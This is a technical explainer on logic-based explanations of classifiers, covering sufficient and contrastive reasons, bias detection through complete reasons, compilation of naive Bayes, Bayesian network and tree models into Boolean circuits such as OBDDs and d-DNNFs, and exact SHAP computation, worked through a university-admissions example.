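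A decision can stay the same when several of its "necessary" features change at once. The earlier classifier admits + + + +, + − − + and anyone with exactly one of the four features. For + + + + the only sufficient reason is the full set, so all four features are necessary. Changing the exam result alone leads to rejection, but changing both the exam result and first-applicant status gives + − − +, which the classifier admits. Darwiche and Hirth prove that changing exactly one necessary yes/no feature always reverses the decision. If the decision stays the same after several change, it has entirely different sufficient reasons.

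### The complete reason, and what it reveals about bias

The complete reason for a decision is all of its sufficient reasons joined by OR. For + + − − it is "failed exam AND poor grades". For + + + + it is

(W AND G) OR (W AND F AND E) OR (F AND E AND G)

An equivalent way to write this formula is

(W OR F) AND (W OR E) AND (W OR G) AND (F OR G) AND (E OR G)

The brackets are now the five contrastive explanations. Darwiche and Ji (2022) show in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* that this holds in general if one lists every minimal bracket (the formula's prime implicates). To make the formula false, an applicant has to make at least one bracket false, which means changing every feature in it. One formula therefore contains both kinds of explanation, and it can stay compact even when there are too many sufficient reasons to list. The time needed to compute it depends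 on the form of the model, which is one reason to turn classifiers into circuits.

For the applicant + + + +, the complete reason matches the classifier's whole admission rule only because this applicant has every qualification. Darwiche describes the complete reason as the weakest condition that guarantees the decision and uses only the instance's own values, combined with AND and OR. Without the restriction to those values, the weakest condition would always be the full rule for the class, and every rejected applicant would receive the same explanation.

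Darwiche and Hirth use the complete reason to test for bias. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender or ethnicity, could have changed it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. This follows from the duality, because changing a set of features can change the decision if and only if the set contains at least one feature from every sufficient reason.

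Their example is a classifier that admits applicants who have good grades and also meet at least one of three conditions, which are passing the exam, being male and coming from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. His sufficient reasons are "good grades and male" and "good grades and rich hometown". Both contain a protected feature, so the decision is biased.

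An audit that changed one protected feature at a time would miss this. If Bob were not male, the classifier would still admit him because of his hometown, and if he came from a poorer town, it would still admit him because he is male. Changing both would lead to rejection. The complete reason, good grades AND (male OR rich hometown), reveals this dependence because the part in parentheses contains only protected features.

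The reasons behind an unbiased decision can also show that a classifier is biased. Lisa, who was admitted, has good grades, passed the exam, is not male and comes from a rich hometown. Her sufficient reasons are "good grades and passed exam" and "good grades and rich hometown". The decision does not depend on her hometown, because her grades and exam result are enough for admission. But "rich hometown" cannot be dropped from the second reason, so good grades alone do not guarantee admission. Some applicant with good grades must therefore be rejected who would have been admitted with a rich hometown. In Darwiche and Hirth's example, Nancy and Heather both have good grades, failed the exam and are not male, but only Heather comes from a rich hometown, and only she is admitted.

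The inference works in only one direction. When an applicant has poor grades but passed the exam, the poor grades are the only sufficient reason for the rejection. An auditor who looked only at such rejections would find no protected feature in the reasons and might wrongly clear the classifier. The definition also depends on the list of protected features. If postcode was not on the list, a classifier could use it as a stand-in for ethnicity and its decisions could still pass the test.

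### One instance, the whole feature space

A sufficient reason starts from one instance but gives a rule for the whole feature space. "Work experience and good grades" explains the admission of + + + +, and it also guarantees admission for + − − +, + − + + and + + − +. Marques-Silva calls such explanations "localized" rather than local. The rule does not cover every admission, since the classifier also admits − + + +, who has no work experience.

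This reach can make a correct explanation disconcerting. Darwiche gives the example of a neural network, trained to tell zeros from ones, that correctly classified a 16-by-16-pixel image of a handwritten zero. One sufficient reason for the decision consists of three white pixels. The network will classify any image with those three pixels white as a zero, whatever the other 253 look like. The explanation accurately describes the network, even though nobody would accept it as a description of a zero, and the developer can learn something from it that the correct classification did not show.

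### When one decision has billions of explanations

Three sufficient reasons are easy to read, but a decision can have many more. The Republican's voting record that Shih and colleagues analysed has 30, and only two of them are as short as nine votes. Across all possible voting records, the classifier has 506 different sufficient reasons, each between nine and 13 votes long, so fewer than nine votes are never enough to determine its decision.

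Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, found a far more extreme case in a type of model that people usually consider easy to interpret. A decision tree's output for one image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons, some of which had very little in common. Considering only the shortest reasons does not solve the problem in general, because their number can also grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

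Each of these explanations is true, but a user who sees only one may conclude that the features it leaves out did not affect the decision. Whoever issues the explanation can also pick a convenient one. The university could tell Lisa that her grades and exam result were enough and never mention her hometown. It could not do this with Bob, because every sufficient reason in his case includes a protected feature.

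Audemard and colleagues conclude that a single sufficient reason is not informative enough, and suggest reporting the necessary and relevant features, which they can compute efficiently for decision trees. They also show that one can list all the contrastive explanations of a decision tree's output in polynomial time, which makes them easier to list in full than its sufficient reasons.

A decision can have many explanations partly because the standard definitions treat impossible inputs as possible. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) shows that these definitions can produce superfluous and redundant explanations when features depend on one another, and proposes definitions that account for these dependencies.

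Another response is to combine all the sufficient reasons into a score for each feature. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) proposes three ways to do this, drawing on indices of voting power. The simplest score counts the sufficient reasons that contain the feature. For + + + + this produces a four-way tie, since W, F, E and G each occur in two of the three. If each sufficient reason instead gives its features equal shares of one point, W and G get 5/6 each and F and E get 2/3 each. Both rules use the same three exact explanations, but whether work experience counts for more than the exam depends on the rule.

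## Why turn a model into a Boolean circuit?

Proving that k of n yes/no features are sufficient requires ruling out exceptions among 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ inputs. Sampling may find an exception, but it can't prove that there are none unless the samples include all of those inputs. Suppose an explanation fixes two of 50 features and holds for all but one of the 281 trillion inputs it covers. A million random samples would have about one chance in 281 million of including the exception.

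How long a proof takes depends heavily on the form of the model.

### Checking sufficiency is hard in general

A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes a yes/no output from yes/no inputs. (In mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, "circuit" means something else: a part of a trained network that carries out a particular task.)

For an unrestricted circuit, deciding whether a set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if, whenever the answer is "no", there is a counterexample that a computer can check quickly. Here the counterexample is an input that shares those feature values but gets a different decision, and checking it takes one evaluation of the circuit.

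"Complete" means that the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in coNP. This is true of testing sufficiency because such a test can be used to check whether a formula is true for all inputs, which is a standard coNP-complete problem. The first step is to evaluate the formula on any one input. If it is false there, it is not true for all inputs. If it is true there, it is true for all inputs exactly when the empty set of features is sufficient for that decision, since the empty set is sufficient only if the classifier makes the same decision for everyone. A fast general test for sufficiency would therefore give a fast test for every problem in coNP, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

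Related questions are just as hard. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* that it is coNP-complete to determine whether reversing a decision takes more than a given number of feature changes.

But questions about some models are much easier to answer than questions about others. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, compare seven families of classifiers on nine tasks, such as finding one sufficient reason or counting the inputs in a class. For decision trees, all nine take polynomial time. For random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network, none of the nine does unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. The difference comes from how each family represents a function, because every family can express every yes/no function. In their running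 example, they write the same four-feature rule for recognizing hollyhocks as a tree, a forest and a neural network, among other forms.

### An equivalent circuit has the same explanations

Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations depend only on the classifier's decisions. A circuit that makes the same decision as the model on every input therefore has the same explanations, even if it looks nothing like the model. For the admissions classifier, such a circuit contains neither the prior of 0.30 nor any of the eight rates.

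Turning a probabilistic model into a Boolean circuit makes checking whether a set of features is sufficient a logic problem. The first step is to condition the circuit on the set, which means replacing each of its features with that feature's value, true or false. If the classifier admitted the applicant, the set is sufficient when the remaining circuit is valid, meaning true for all values of the other features; if it rejected the applicant, the set is sufficient when the remaining circuit is inconsistent, meaning false for all of them.

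Turning a model into a Boolean circuit doesn't by itself make questions about the model easier to answer. Shi and colleagues, for example, turn each neuron of a neural network into a small circuit and connect the circuits in the same way as the neurons. The resulting circuit is equivalent to the network but may be no easier to analyse. Knowledge compilation is the field that studies how to rewrite such circuits so that certain questions become easy to answer.

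### Two properties that make the answers cheap

Most forms in this field start from negation normal form (NNF), in which NOT may apply only to the circuit's inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, converting a circuit to NNF at most doubles its size. NNF alone makes none of the relevant questions easier, but two further properties do.

A circuit is decomposable if the inputs of each AND gate share no features. This makes it easy to test whether the circuit can ever be true, because a single pass from bottom to top is enough. An OR gate can be true if any of its inputs can. An AND gate can be true if each of its inputs can, because inputs that share no features can be made true independently. This rule can fail when inputs share a feature, since W and NOT W can each be true but not together.

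A circuit is deterministic if no two inputs of the same OR gate can be true together. The number of cases that make the gate true is then the sum of the numbers for its inputs. The admissions formula, (W AND G) OR (W AND F AND E) OR (F AND E AND G), is decomposable but not deterministic. Its three parts cover four, two and two applicants, which adds up to eight, but the classifier admits only six because the applicant + + + + satisfies all three parts and is counted three times.

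*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares more than a dozen forms by size and by the questions that can be answered from them in polynomial time. The table shows four of them, plus the sentential decision diagram (SDD), which Darwiche introduced in 2011.

| Form | Requirements | Questions it answers in polynomial time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNF | NOT only on inputs | none of those below | the most compact |
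| DNNF | NNF and decomposable | Is it ever true? Which inputs does it accept? | can be much larger than NNF |
| d-DNNF | DNNF and deterministic | also: Is it always true? How many inputs does it accept? | can be much larger than DNNF |
| SDD | stricter versions of both properties, based on a fixed tree of features | also: Do two SDDs with the same tree compute the same function? | never smaller than the best d-DNNF |
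| OBDD | tests one feature at a time, in a fixed order | also: Do two OBDDs compute the same function? | can be exponentially larger than SDD |

"Much larger" here means by more than any polynomial factor, for some functions. Some of these gaps rest on standard assumptions in complexity theory.

Darwiche and Marquis recommend choosing the most compact form that still supports the queries one needs. A DNNF of the admissions function is enough to check explanations of rejections, because this only requires testing whether the conditioned circuit is ever true. Checking explanations of admissions requires testing whether the circuit is always true, which takes either a d-DNNF or a second DNNF for the opposite function.

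A d-DNNF is also enough for finding explanations. *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) proves that one can find a sufficient reason and a contrastive explanation in polynomial time in any form that supports conditioning and both tests. An earlier result required operations that d-DNNFs, SDDs and OBDDs do not all support efficiently.

The difficulty moves into the compilation, which may take a long time or produce an enormous circuit. Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result that no method can compile every formula into a structure of polynomial size that allows quick answers to even basic questions about what the formula implies, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. But a model has to be compiled only once. A bank, for example, can use the same circuit to explain every loan decision until it changes the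 model.

Most of this theory concerns yes/no features. Masina, Civini and colleagues (2026), in *d-DNNF Modulo Theories*, extend d-DNNFs to formulas with numerical conditions such as x − y ≤ 3. Before compiling a formula, they work out which combinations of conditions are impossible and add this information to it. Standard software can then query the compiled formula, and their first experiments suggest that the method is feasible.

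### The admissions classifier in five nodes

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) resembles a decision tree, but different branches can lead to the same node. On every path, it tests features in the same order and never tests a feature twice. For the admissions classifier, the order W, G, F, E gives a diagram with five decision nodes.

| Node | Tests | If present | If absent | Share admitted from here |
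|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | node 2 | node 3 | 3/8 |
| 2 | G | admit | node 4 | 5/8 |
| 3 | G | node 4 | reject | 1/8 |
| 4 | F | node 5 | reject | 1/4 |
| 5 | E | admit | reject | 1/2 |

An applicant with both W and G gets in, an applicant with neither does not, and an applicant with exactly one of them needs both F and E. Nodes 4 and 5 test "F and E", and both node 2 and node 3 lead there. A decision tree with the same order would need two copies of this test and therefore seven nodes.

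An OBDD is a circuit in compact notation. A node that tests X, with μ below its "present" branch and ν below its "absent" branch, stands for

(X AND μ) OR (NOT X AND ν)

The AND gates are decomposable because X does not occur again in μ or ν. The OR gate is deterministic because X cannot be both present and absent.

To check whether {W, G} is sufficient for the admission of + + + +, one follows the "present" branches of nodes 1 and 2. They lead to "admit" without testing F or E, so the set is sufficient. For {W, F}, one again takes the "present" branch of node 1 but has to try both branches of node 2, because G can vary. If G is absent, the path continues through node 4, where F is present, to node 5. If E is also absent, the path ends at "reject". This path gives the counterexample + + − −, so {W, F} is not sufficient.

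In general, one deletes the branches that contradict the named values and checks whether the opposite decision is still reachable. This takes time proportional to the size of the diagram. The check works only because no path tests a feature twice. If a diagram could test W again, a path might require W to be present in one place and absent in another, and no applicant would correspond to it. Darwiche and Marquis show that without this restriction, none of the questions in their comparison is easy to answer from a decision diagram.

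The same check can find a sufficient reason by removing features one at a time, as long as the opposite decision stays unreachable. For + + + +, if W is removed first, none of the other three can be removed, so the result is {F, E, G}. If F is removed first and then E, the result is {W, G}. The order of removal therefore determines which reason the applicant sees.

The last column of the table shows how to count the applicants who are admitted. The share of inputs that lead to admission at each node is the average of the shares on its two branches, with 1 for "admit" and 0 for "reject". This share is 1/2 at node 5, and at node 2 it is the average of 1 and 1/4, or 5/8. At node 1 it is 3/8, so six of the 16 applicants are admitted.

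The order of the features affects the size of the diagram. The order W, F, E, G needs six nodes instead of five, but the difference can be enormous for larger functions. For example, a classifier might have 20 pairs of features and output yes if both features of at least one pair are present. If the diagram tests the two features of each pair one after the other, it needs 40 decision nodes. If it tests the first feature of every pair before any of the second ones, it must keep track of which first features were present and needs 2,097,150 nodes.

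An SDD can branch on a whole condition instead of a single feature. For the admissions classifier, it could use three mutually exclusive conditions:

(W and G both present) OR (exactly one of W and G present, AND F AND E) OR (neither W nor G present, AND false)

This describes the same three situations as the OBDD, but as a single three-way choice. OBDDs are a special case of SDDs. SDDs are also convenient to build, because one can combine two that use the same tree with AND or OR in polynomial time. Shi and colleagues use this to compile an ordinary circuit gate by gate.

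### Finding every reason

A decision diagram can also produce all of a function's prime implicants, the minimal combinations of values that guarantee a yes. de Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, set out the calculation, which works from the bottom of the diagram to the top. At a node that tests X, with μ and ν below it as before, the prime implicants are

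- those of (μ AND ν), which guarantee a yes whether X is present or absent
- X together with each prime implicant of μ that does not also guarantee ν
- NOT X together with each prime implicant of ν that does not also guarantee μ

For the admissions diagram, node 5 has the prime implicant E and node 4 has FE. At node 2, the "present" branch is always yes and the "absent" branch requires FE. G is therefore enough by itself, and FE is enough with or without G, so the node's prime implicants are G and FE. Node 3 has only GFE. At node 1, GFE guarantees admission with or without work experience. G and FE guarantee it only with work experience, so they become WG and WFE. The diagram's prime implicants are therefore WG, WFE and GFE, the same three as before.

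Using the logical structure in this way avoids a problem with the first algorithm for explaining compiled classifiers, by Shih and colleagues. Darwiche and Hirth point out that this method builds on an algorithm that finds enough prime implicants to reproduce the function, but not necessarily all of them. It can therefore miss sufficient reasons, and an auditor who relies on the list being complete might draw the wrong conclusion about bias.

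Often one does not need to list the sufficient reasons for a decision. The complete reason, which joins them all with OR, can remain a circuit. Darwiche shows that one can compute it in linear time if the inputs of each OR gate share no variables. This condition differs from decomposability, which places the same restriction on AND gates. When the OR-gate condition holds and the features are yes/no, one only has to replace every part of the formula that does not match the instance with "false".

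The rejection of + + − − provides an example. The condition for rejection is

(NOT W OR NOT G) AND (NOT W OR NOT F OR NOT E) AND (NOT F OR NOT E OR NOT G)

No feature occurs twice within the same pair of brackets, so the requirement holds. The applicant has W and F, so NOT W and NOT F become false. This leaves NOT G AND NOT E AND (NOT E OR NOT G), which simplifies to "failed exam AND poor grades", the complete reason from the previous section.

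In an OBDD, the inputs of an OR gate do share a variable, because X is on one side and NOT X on the other. Replacing the parts that don't match would lose some of the reasons. For + + + +, node 2 would shrink to G and node 1 to W AND G, so WFE and FEG would disappear. Darwiche and Hirth solve this by first adding (μ AND ν) as a third input to every OR gate. This doesn't change any decision, because if both μ and ν are true, the gate is already true whatever X is. But the added input preserves the combinations that work regardless of X when the parts are replaced. Node 2 then becomes G OR (F AND E), and node 1 becomes the complete reason. Both steps take linear time, even if the decision has exponentially many sufficient reasons.

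The resulting circuit is easy to query because it contains only values that the instance has. A feature is necessary if the circuit can't be true once that feature's value is set to false. The decision is biased exactly when the circuit outputs false with all the protected values set to false and all the unprotected ones set to true. Bob's complete reason, good grades AND (male OR rich hometown), outputs false under this test, so the decision is biased.

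### Questions that require counting

One call to a solver can determine whether a set of features is sufficient, because the solver only has to find one exception or show that none exists. That call doesn't count the exceptions, but a deterministic, decomposable circuit can provide the number.

The precision of an explanation, which Anchors estimates by sampling, is one example. Finding the precision of "poor grades" as an explanation for rejection means taking the "absent" branch at nodes 2 and 3. Node 2 then has a share of 1/4 and node 3 has 0, so node 1 has 1/8. One-eighth of applicants with poor grades get in, so the precision is 87.5%, the same as from the full decision table.

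If some values are more likely than others, the calculation still works with a weighted average at each node instead of a plain one, as long as the features are independent. In the naive Bayes model, features are independent only within each class, so we can do the calculation separately for the "admit" and "reject" classes, then combine the results, weighting each by how common that class is among applicants with poor grades. This gives the earlier figure of 99.3%, again without sampling.

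Shi and colleagues use compiled circuits to measure average robustness, the average number of features that must change to reverse a decision. In the admissions classifier, changing one feature is enough for 12 of the 16 applicants, and the other four need two changes, so the average is 1.25. Accuracy doesn't reliably predict robustness. In a case study with handwritten digits, two neural networks trained on the same data were both highly accurate but differed greatly in robustness.

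### Exact SHAP scores

SHAP scores also depend on counting. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2020) shows how to compute them exactly in polynomial time for these circuits, without going through all 2ⁿ sets of features.

In the Shapley formula, the weight of a set depends only on its size, so it is enough to compute the total for all sets of size k, for each k. An accepted input that agrees with the instance on exactly ℓ features counts toward C(ℓ, k) of those sets, because there are C(ℓ, k) ways to choose k of the ℓ features. So the algorithm only needs to count the accepted inputs that agree with the instance on exactly ℓ features, for each ℓ.

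These numbers are easy to compute one gate at a time. At a deterministic OR gate, one first adjusts the circuit so that both inputs contain the same features, then adds the numbers for those inputs. At a decomposable AND gate, one considers every way to split the ℓ agreements between the two inputs, multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the products. At a NOT gate, one takes the number of all inputs with ℓ agreements and subtracts the number of those that are accepted. With 30 features, each gate needs at most 31 numbers, whereas the formula involves more than a billion sets.

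The score of W for the applicant + + + + shows how this works. The table covers the other three features, first with W present and then with W absent.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted with W, by number of agreements ℓ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Admitted without W, by number of agreements ℓ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total with W, by set size k | 5 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Total without W, by set size k | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

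For example, when k = 1, the total with W is 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 10. Subtracting the last row from the row above it and dividing by 2⁴⁻ᵏ gives the total gain from adding W to sets of each size: 1/4, 7/8, 3/4 and 0. The Shapley weights for these sizes are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4. The weighted sum is 1/16 + 7/96 + 1/16 = 19/96, which matches the direct calculation.

Arenas and colleagues prove that computing SHAP scores is #P-hard if the circuit lacks either decomposability or determinism. #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP, and researchers do not expect to find fast algorithms for its hardest problems. An instance's SHAP scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output on that instance and its average output, so anyone who has all the scores can work out how many inputs the classifier accepts. Computing the scores is therefore at least as hard as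 counting those inputs.

Approximation does not always help either. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, a 2021 extension of this work by the same researchers, considers formulas that join AND terms with OR, as the admissions formula does. For such formulas, one can efficiently estimate the number of accepted inputs to any chosen relative accuracy. But under standard assumptions, no efficient method can do this for SHAP scores, even if each term has at most two features and there is no NOT. Even deciding which of two features has the higher score is hard for formulas without NOT. Sampling methods may still work well on many models, but they can't guarantee this accuracy in polynomial time for every model of this simple kind.

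### What remains hard on a good circuit

De Colnet and Marquis note that some functions of n features have on the order of 3ⁿ/n prime implicants, which is more than the 2ⁿ possible inputs when n is large. Nobody could read them all, so it matters how quickly a program can produce the first few. Their algorithm for Decision-DNNF circuits (a type of d-DNNF that includes OBDDs) finds k prime implicants in time polynomial in k and the size of the circuit.

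Listing only the prime implicants that explain a particular decision seems to be harder than listing all of them. When a program lists all prime implicants from the bottom up, the list at a node is never shorter than the lists at the nodes directly below it, so the program wastes little work. But for a single instance, a lower node may have more sufficient reasons than the node above it, so the program may build long lists and then discard most of them.

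de Colnet and Marquis don't prove that a better method is impossible. They show that listing all the sufficient reasons in time polynomial in the size of the diagram and the number of reasons, even for decision trees, would solve a long-standing open problem about listing minimal hitting sets. Huang and colleagues get around this by using a solver, with one call for each explanation.

Researchers also combine circuits with solvers to find the explanation with the fewest features. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) presents a language in which users can specify the kind of explanation they want, including the shortest. For deterministic, decomposable circuits, computing an explanation takes at most a polynomial number of solver calls, though each call may be slow in the worst case.

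### The circuit has to match the model exactly

All these results are about the circuit. They carry over to the model only if the two make the same decision on every input.

Compilation is not always exact. Shi and colleagues can compile a neuron faster if its weights are whole numbers, so they suggest scaling up real-valued weights and cutting off the remaining decimals. The circuit then matches the simplified neuron, which may differ from the original on inputs close to the threshold.

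In the admissions example, + + + − is the admitted applicant closest to the threshold, with a probability of 0.5642. Suppose a careless compilation turned this decision into a rejection and left the other 15 unchanged. The circuit would then compute (W AND G) OR (F AND E AND G), which is never true without good grades. A program could correctly prove that poor grades alone are sufficient for rejection by this circuit, but the explanation would be false for the real classifier, because it admits + + + − despite poor grades.

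## How is a classifier compiled, and how large can it be?

The simplest compiler would run the model on every input and record the decisions. This works for the 16 possible university applicants, but not for a classifier with 50 yes/no features. Practical compilers save work by detecting that two groups of inputs will lead to the same decisions before going through both groups in full.

### Merging equivalent branches

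*Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) does this for naive Bayes classifiers by tracking the odds. In the admissions example, a 0.30 prior probability of admission means odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.429. Each observed feature multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, its rate in the "admit" class divided by its rate in the "reject" class. Having work experience multiplies the odds by 0.96/0.10 = 9.6, and lacking it multiplies them by 0.04/0.90, or about 0.044. The classifier admits an applicant if the final odds are at least 1.

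Once the compiler has fixed W and G, what remains is a smaller naive Bayes classifier for F and E, with new starting odds.

| W | G | Odds after W and G | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 36.3 | everyone |
| + | − | 0.139 | applicants with both F and E |
| − | + | 0.168 | applicants with both F and E |
| − | − | 0.0006 | nobody |

The two middle rows have different odds but lead to the same decision for each combination of values of F and E, so the compiler can use one node for both, node 4 of the diagram in the previous section.

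The compiler stores an interval of odds with each node so that it can recognize the match without testing F and E again. Having both F and E multiplies the odds by 9.33, and the next best combination, F without E, multiplies them by 2.47. The remaining classifier therefore admits only applicants with both features when its starting odds are at least 1/9.33 = 0.107 and below 1/2.47 = 0.405. Once the compiler has built the node for the second row and stored this interval, it can reuse the node for the third row, whose odds of 0.168 are in the interval.

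The compiler computes these intervals from the bottom of the diagram up. The node that tests only E is correct for odds from 0.375 up to 1.417. Having F multiplies the odds by 3.5, so the node above it is correct only for odds from 0.375/3.5 up to 1.417/3.5, which gives the same 0.107 and 0.405. Its other branch, where F is absent and everyone is rejected, is correct for any odds below 1, so it doesn't narrow the interval.

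The interval at the top of the diagram shows how much the prior could change without affecting any decision. The admissions classifier would make the same 16 decisions and have the same explanations with any prior from 24.9% to 50.8%.

Shih and colleagues describe a simpler version that expands every branch by one feature, merges equivalent branches, and repeats with the next feature. It may be slower in practice but has the same worst-case bounds.

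### How large the diagram can get

The number of nodes at each level has two limits. After k of the n yes/no features, there are at most 2ᵏ branches, one for each combination so far. The remaining features set the other limit. Their 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations can be ranked from most to least favourable, and the starting odds determine only how far down this ranking the classification is still yes. The cutoff can fall in 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 places, so there are at most that many different sub-classifiers. With F and E remaining, for example, the limit is five.

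The first limit rises from level to level while the second falls, and they meet about halfway through the features. The diagram therefore has O(2ⁿᐟ²) nodes, or O(bⁿᐟ²) if each feature has at most b values, and building it takes O(n·bⁿᐟ²) time. For 50 yes/no features, the diagram has at most about 101 million nodes. Chan and Darwiche concluded that their method could handle classifiers of about this size in practice.

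Real classifiers often need far fewer nodes than the bound allows. The table shows four classifiers that Chan and Darwiche trained on public datasets. For each, it gives the size of the smallest diagram they found after trying 102 feature orders.

| Dataset | Features | Possible inputs | Upper bound on nodes | Nodes in smallest diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 16 | 65,536 | 774 | 396 |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 46,794 | 9,644 |
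| Chess endgames | 36 | 10¹¹ | 917,488 | 59,905 |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 10¹⁴ | 10⁸ | 43,638 |

Building a diagram with about 60,000 nodes took less than five seconds. The mushroom classifier compiles especially well because many of its probabilities are 0 or 1, so a single feature value can settle the decision. Merging shrank the diagrams much less for classifiers with random probabilities. With 30 yes/no features, their diagrams had about half to two-thirds as many nodes as the bound allows.

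No compiler is likely to be fast for every naive Bayes classifier. Shih and colleagues prove that compiling one is NP-hard, using the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. They give each number its own feature, which adds the number to the log-odds if present and subtracts it if absent. The prior is even, and the classifier outputs yes if the total is above zero.

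For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the eight inputs have totals of 6, 4, 2, 0, 0, −2, −4 and −6. Every total has a counterpart with the opposite sign, so if none were zero, exactly half the inputs would get a yes. Only three of the eight do, so at least one total must be zero, which means the numbers can be split equally (1 + 2 = 3). A decision diagram makes it easy to count the inputs that get a yes, so a fast compiler would give a fast way to solve the splitting problem, which is NP-complete.

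### The voting classifier

The classifier that predicts the party of US House members compiles into a diagram with 630 nodes. It labels 32,256 of the 65,536 possible voting records Republican.

For the Republican discussed earlier, one of the two shortest sufficient reasons consists of four yes votes and five no votes. The yes votes were on freezing physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador, the right to sue under the Superfund environmental law, and crime. The no votes were on the budget resolution, an anti-satellite test ban, aid to the Nicaraguan contras, the MX missile, and duty-free exports.

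Shih and colleagues also use the diagram to find that at most four of this member's seven yes votes could have been no votes without changing the prediction. In one such case, the remaining yes votes are on physicians' fees, El Salvador and crime, the three issues with the fewest Republican no votes in the data. These three votes are not a sufficient reason, because they guarantee the prediction only if the member votes no on everything else. But they are easier to take in than nine votes, and computing them takes time linear in the size of the diagram.

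### Bayesian networks with hidden variables

A Bayesian network can represent more complicated relationships than naive Bayes. It is a graph of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Some variables may be hidden. For example, a disease might cause two conditions that a doctor cannot observe directly but that affect the test results.

Shih and colleagues extended the merging method to certain tree-shaped networks, with a weaker bound of O(b³ⁿᐟ⁴). A later compiler could handle networks of any shape, but only if they had two classes. The method in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) allows more than two classes and is usually much faster.

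Their compiler starts from a jointree, a standard structure for calculating probabilities in Bayesian networks. A jointree arranges overlapping clusters of variables in a tree. The variables shared by two neighbouring clusters form a separator. Given the values in the separator, the variables on one side carry no further information about those on the other. The feature tree is a part of the jointree that connects the class variable to all the features.

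The compiler moves through the feature tree and fixes features as it goes. Let u be the values fixed so far, v the values of the remaining features and s the values of the separator between them. For an input x made up of u and v, the difference between classes i and j is

P(yᵢ, x) − P(yⱼ, x) = Σₛ [ P(yᵢ, u, s) − P(yⱼ, u, s) ] · P(v | s)

The probabilities P(v | s) are never negative, so if the difference in square brackets is zero or negative for every s, class i cannot beat class j, whatever values the remaining features take. The compiler can then stop and mark the whole branch as outside class i. If the difference is positive for every s and every rival class, the whole branch belongs to class i. In all other cases the compiler has to continue.

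Suppose the separator is one yes/no variable. If class 1 has weights of 0.20 and 0.10 for the variable's two values and class 2 has 0.25 and 0.15, class 1 can no longer be the predicted class, because its weight is lower for both values. If class 2 has 0.25 and 0.05 instead, the result may still depend on the remaining features.

The compiler first builds a decomposable circuit for the inputs outside the class, then negates it. This produces a circuit for the class in which the inputs of each OR gate share no variables, the property needed to compute complete reasons quickly.

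Zhang and Darwiche tested the method on 554 problems from five Bayesian networks with 54 to 223 variables, allowing four hours per problem. Their compiler solved 492 and the earlier one solved 166. On four hard problems from the largest network, each with 22 yes/no features, the two compilers compare as follows.

| Class variable | Earlier compiler, seconds | Earlier circuit, nodes | New compiler, seconds | New circuit, nodes |
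|---|---|---|---|---|
| TK | 11,708 | 47 | 12 | 5 |
| CNBG | 24,374 | 2,893 | 30 | 2,453 |
| MDA | 26,614 | 5,454 | 1,936 | 2,894 |
| VKE | 27,495 | 2,107 | 262 | 1,725 |

For CNBG, compilation time fell from almost seven hours to half a minute. The circuits are similar in size, so the gain is mainly in speed. The compiler's running time is still exponential in width, a measure that depends on the network's structure and the number of features. For this network with all 22 features, the average width was 27.7, compared with 40 for running the model on every input. If all the variables are yes/no, the lower width makes the worst-case bound about 5,000 times smaller.

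None of the problems had more than 30 features. Two of the networks have 60 and 117 variables that could serve as features, but the tests used only 27 to 30 of them at a time. The benchmark also contained only two-class problems, because the earlier compiler cannot handle others.

A small medical example shows the method with three classes. A patient has high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate, and the classifier diagnoses disease type 2. If the patient's blood pressure were normal, the diagnosis would be type 1. It would be type 0 only if two findings changed, such as a negative scan and normal blood pressure. A compiler limited to two classes would have to merge two of these three diagnoses.

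### Decision trees and random forests

Decision trees are much easier to compile. Each path from the root to a leaf is a list of conditions joined by AND, and the circuit for a class joins all the paths to that class with OR.

Numerical features cause no loss of accuracy here. *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests* (Choi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a tree that compares X with 2 and 6 and Y with −7. The tree treats an X of 3 and an X of 5 the same way because both lie between 2 and 6. Three intervals for X and two for Y therefore reproduce all its decisions exactly. Darwiche warns that the number of intervals can become large, and mentions random forests with features that needed thousands.

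To use ordinary Boolean software, one still has to turn the intervals into yes/no variables, and some encodings lose explanations. An obvious encoding, with one variable for "X is at least 2" and another for "X is at least 6", cannot express "X is below 2 or at least 6" by joining these variables only with AND. In the example from Choi and colleagues, that condition together with a Y below −7 is a valid explanation of a negative decision, which this encoding would miss. They solve the problem by using one variable per interval and describing a set of intervals by the ones it rules out.

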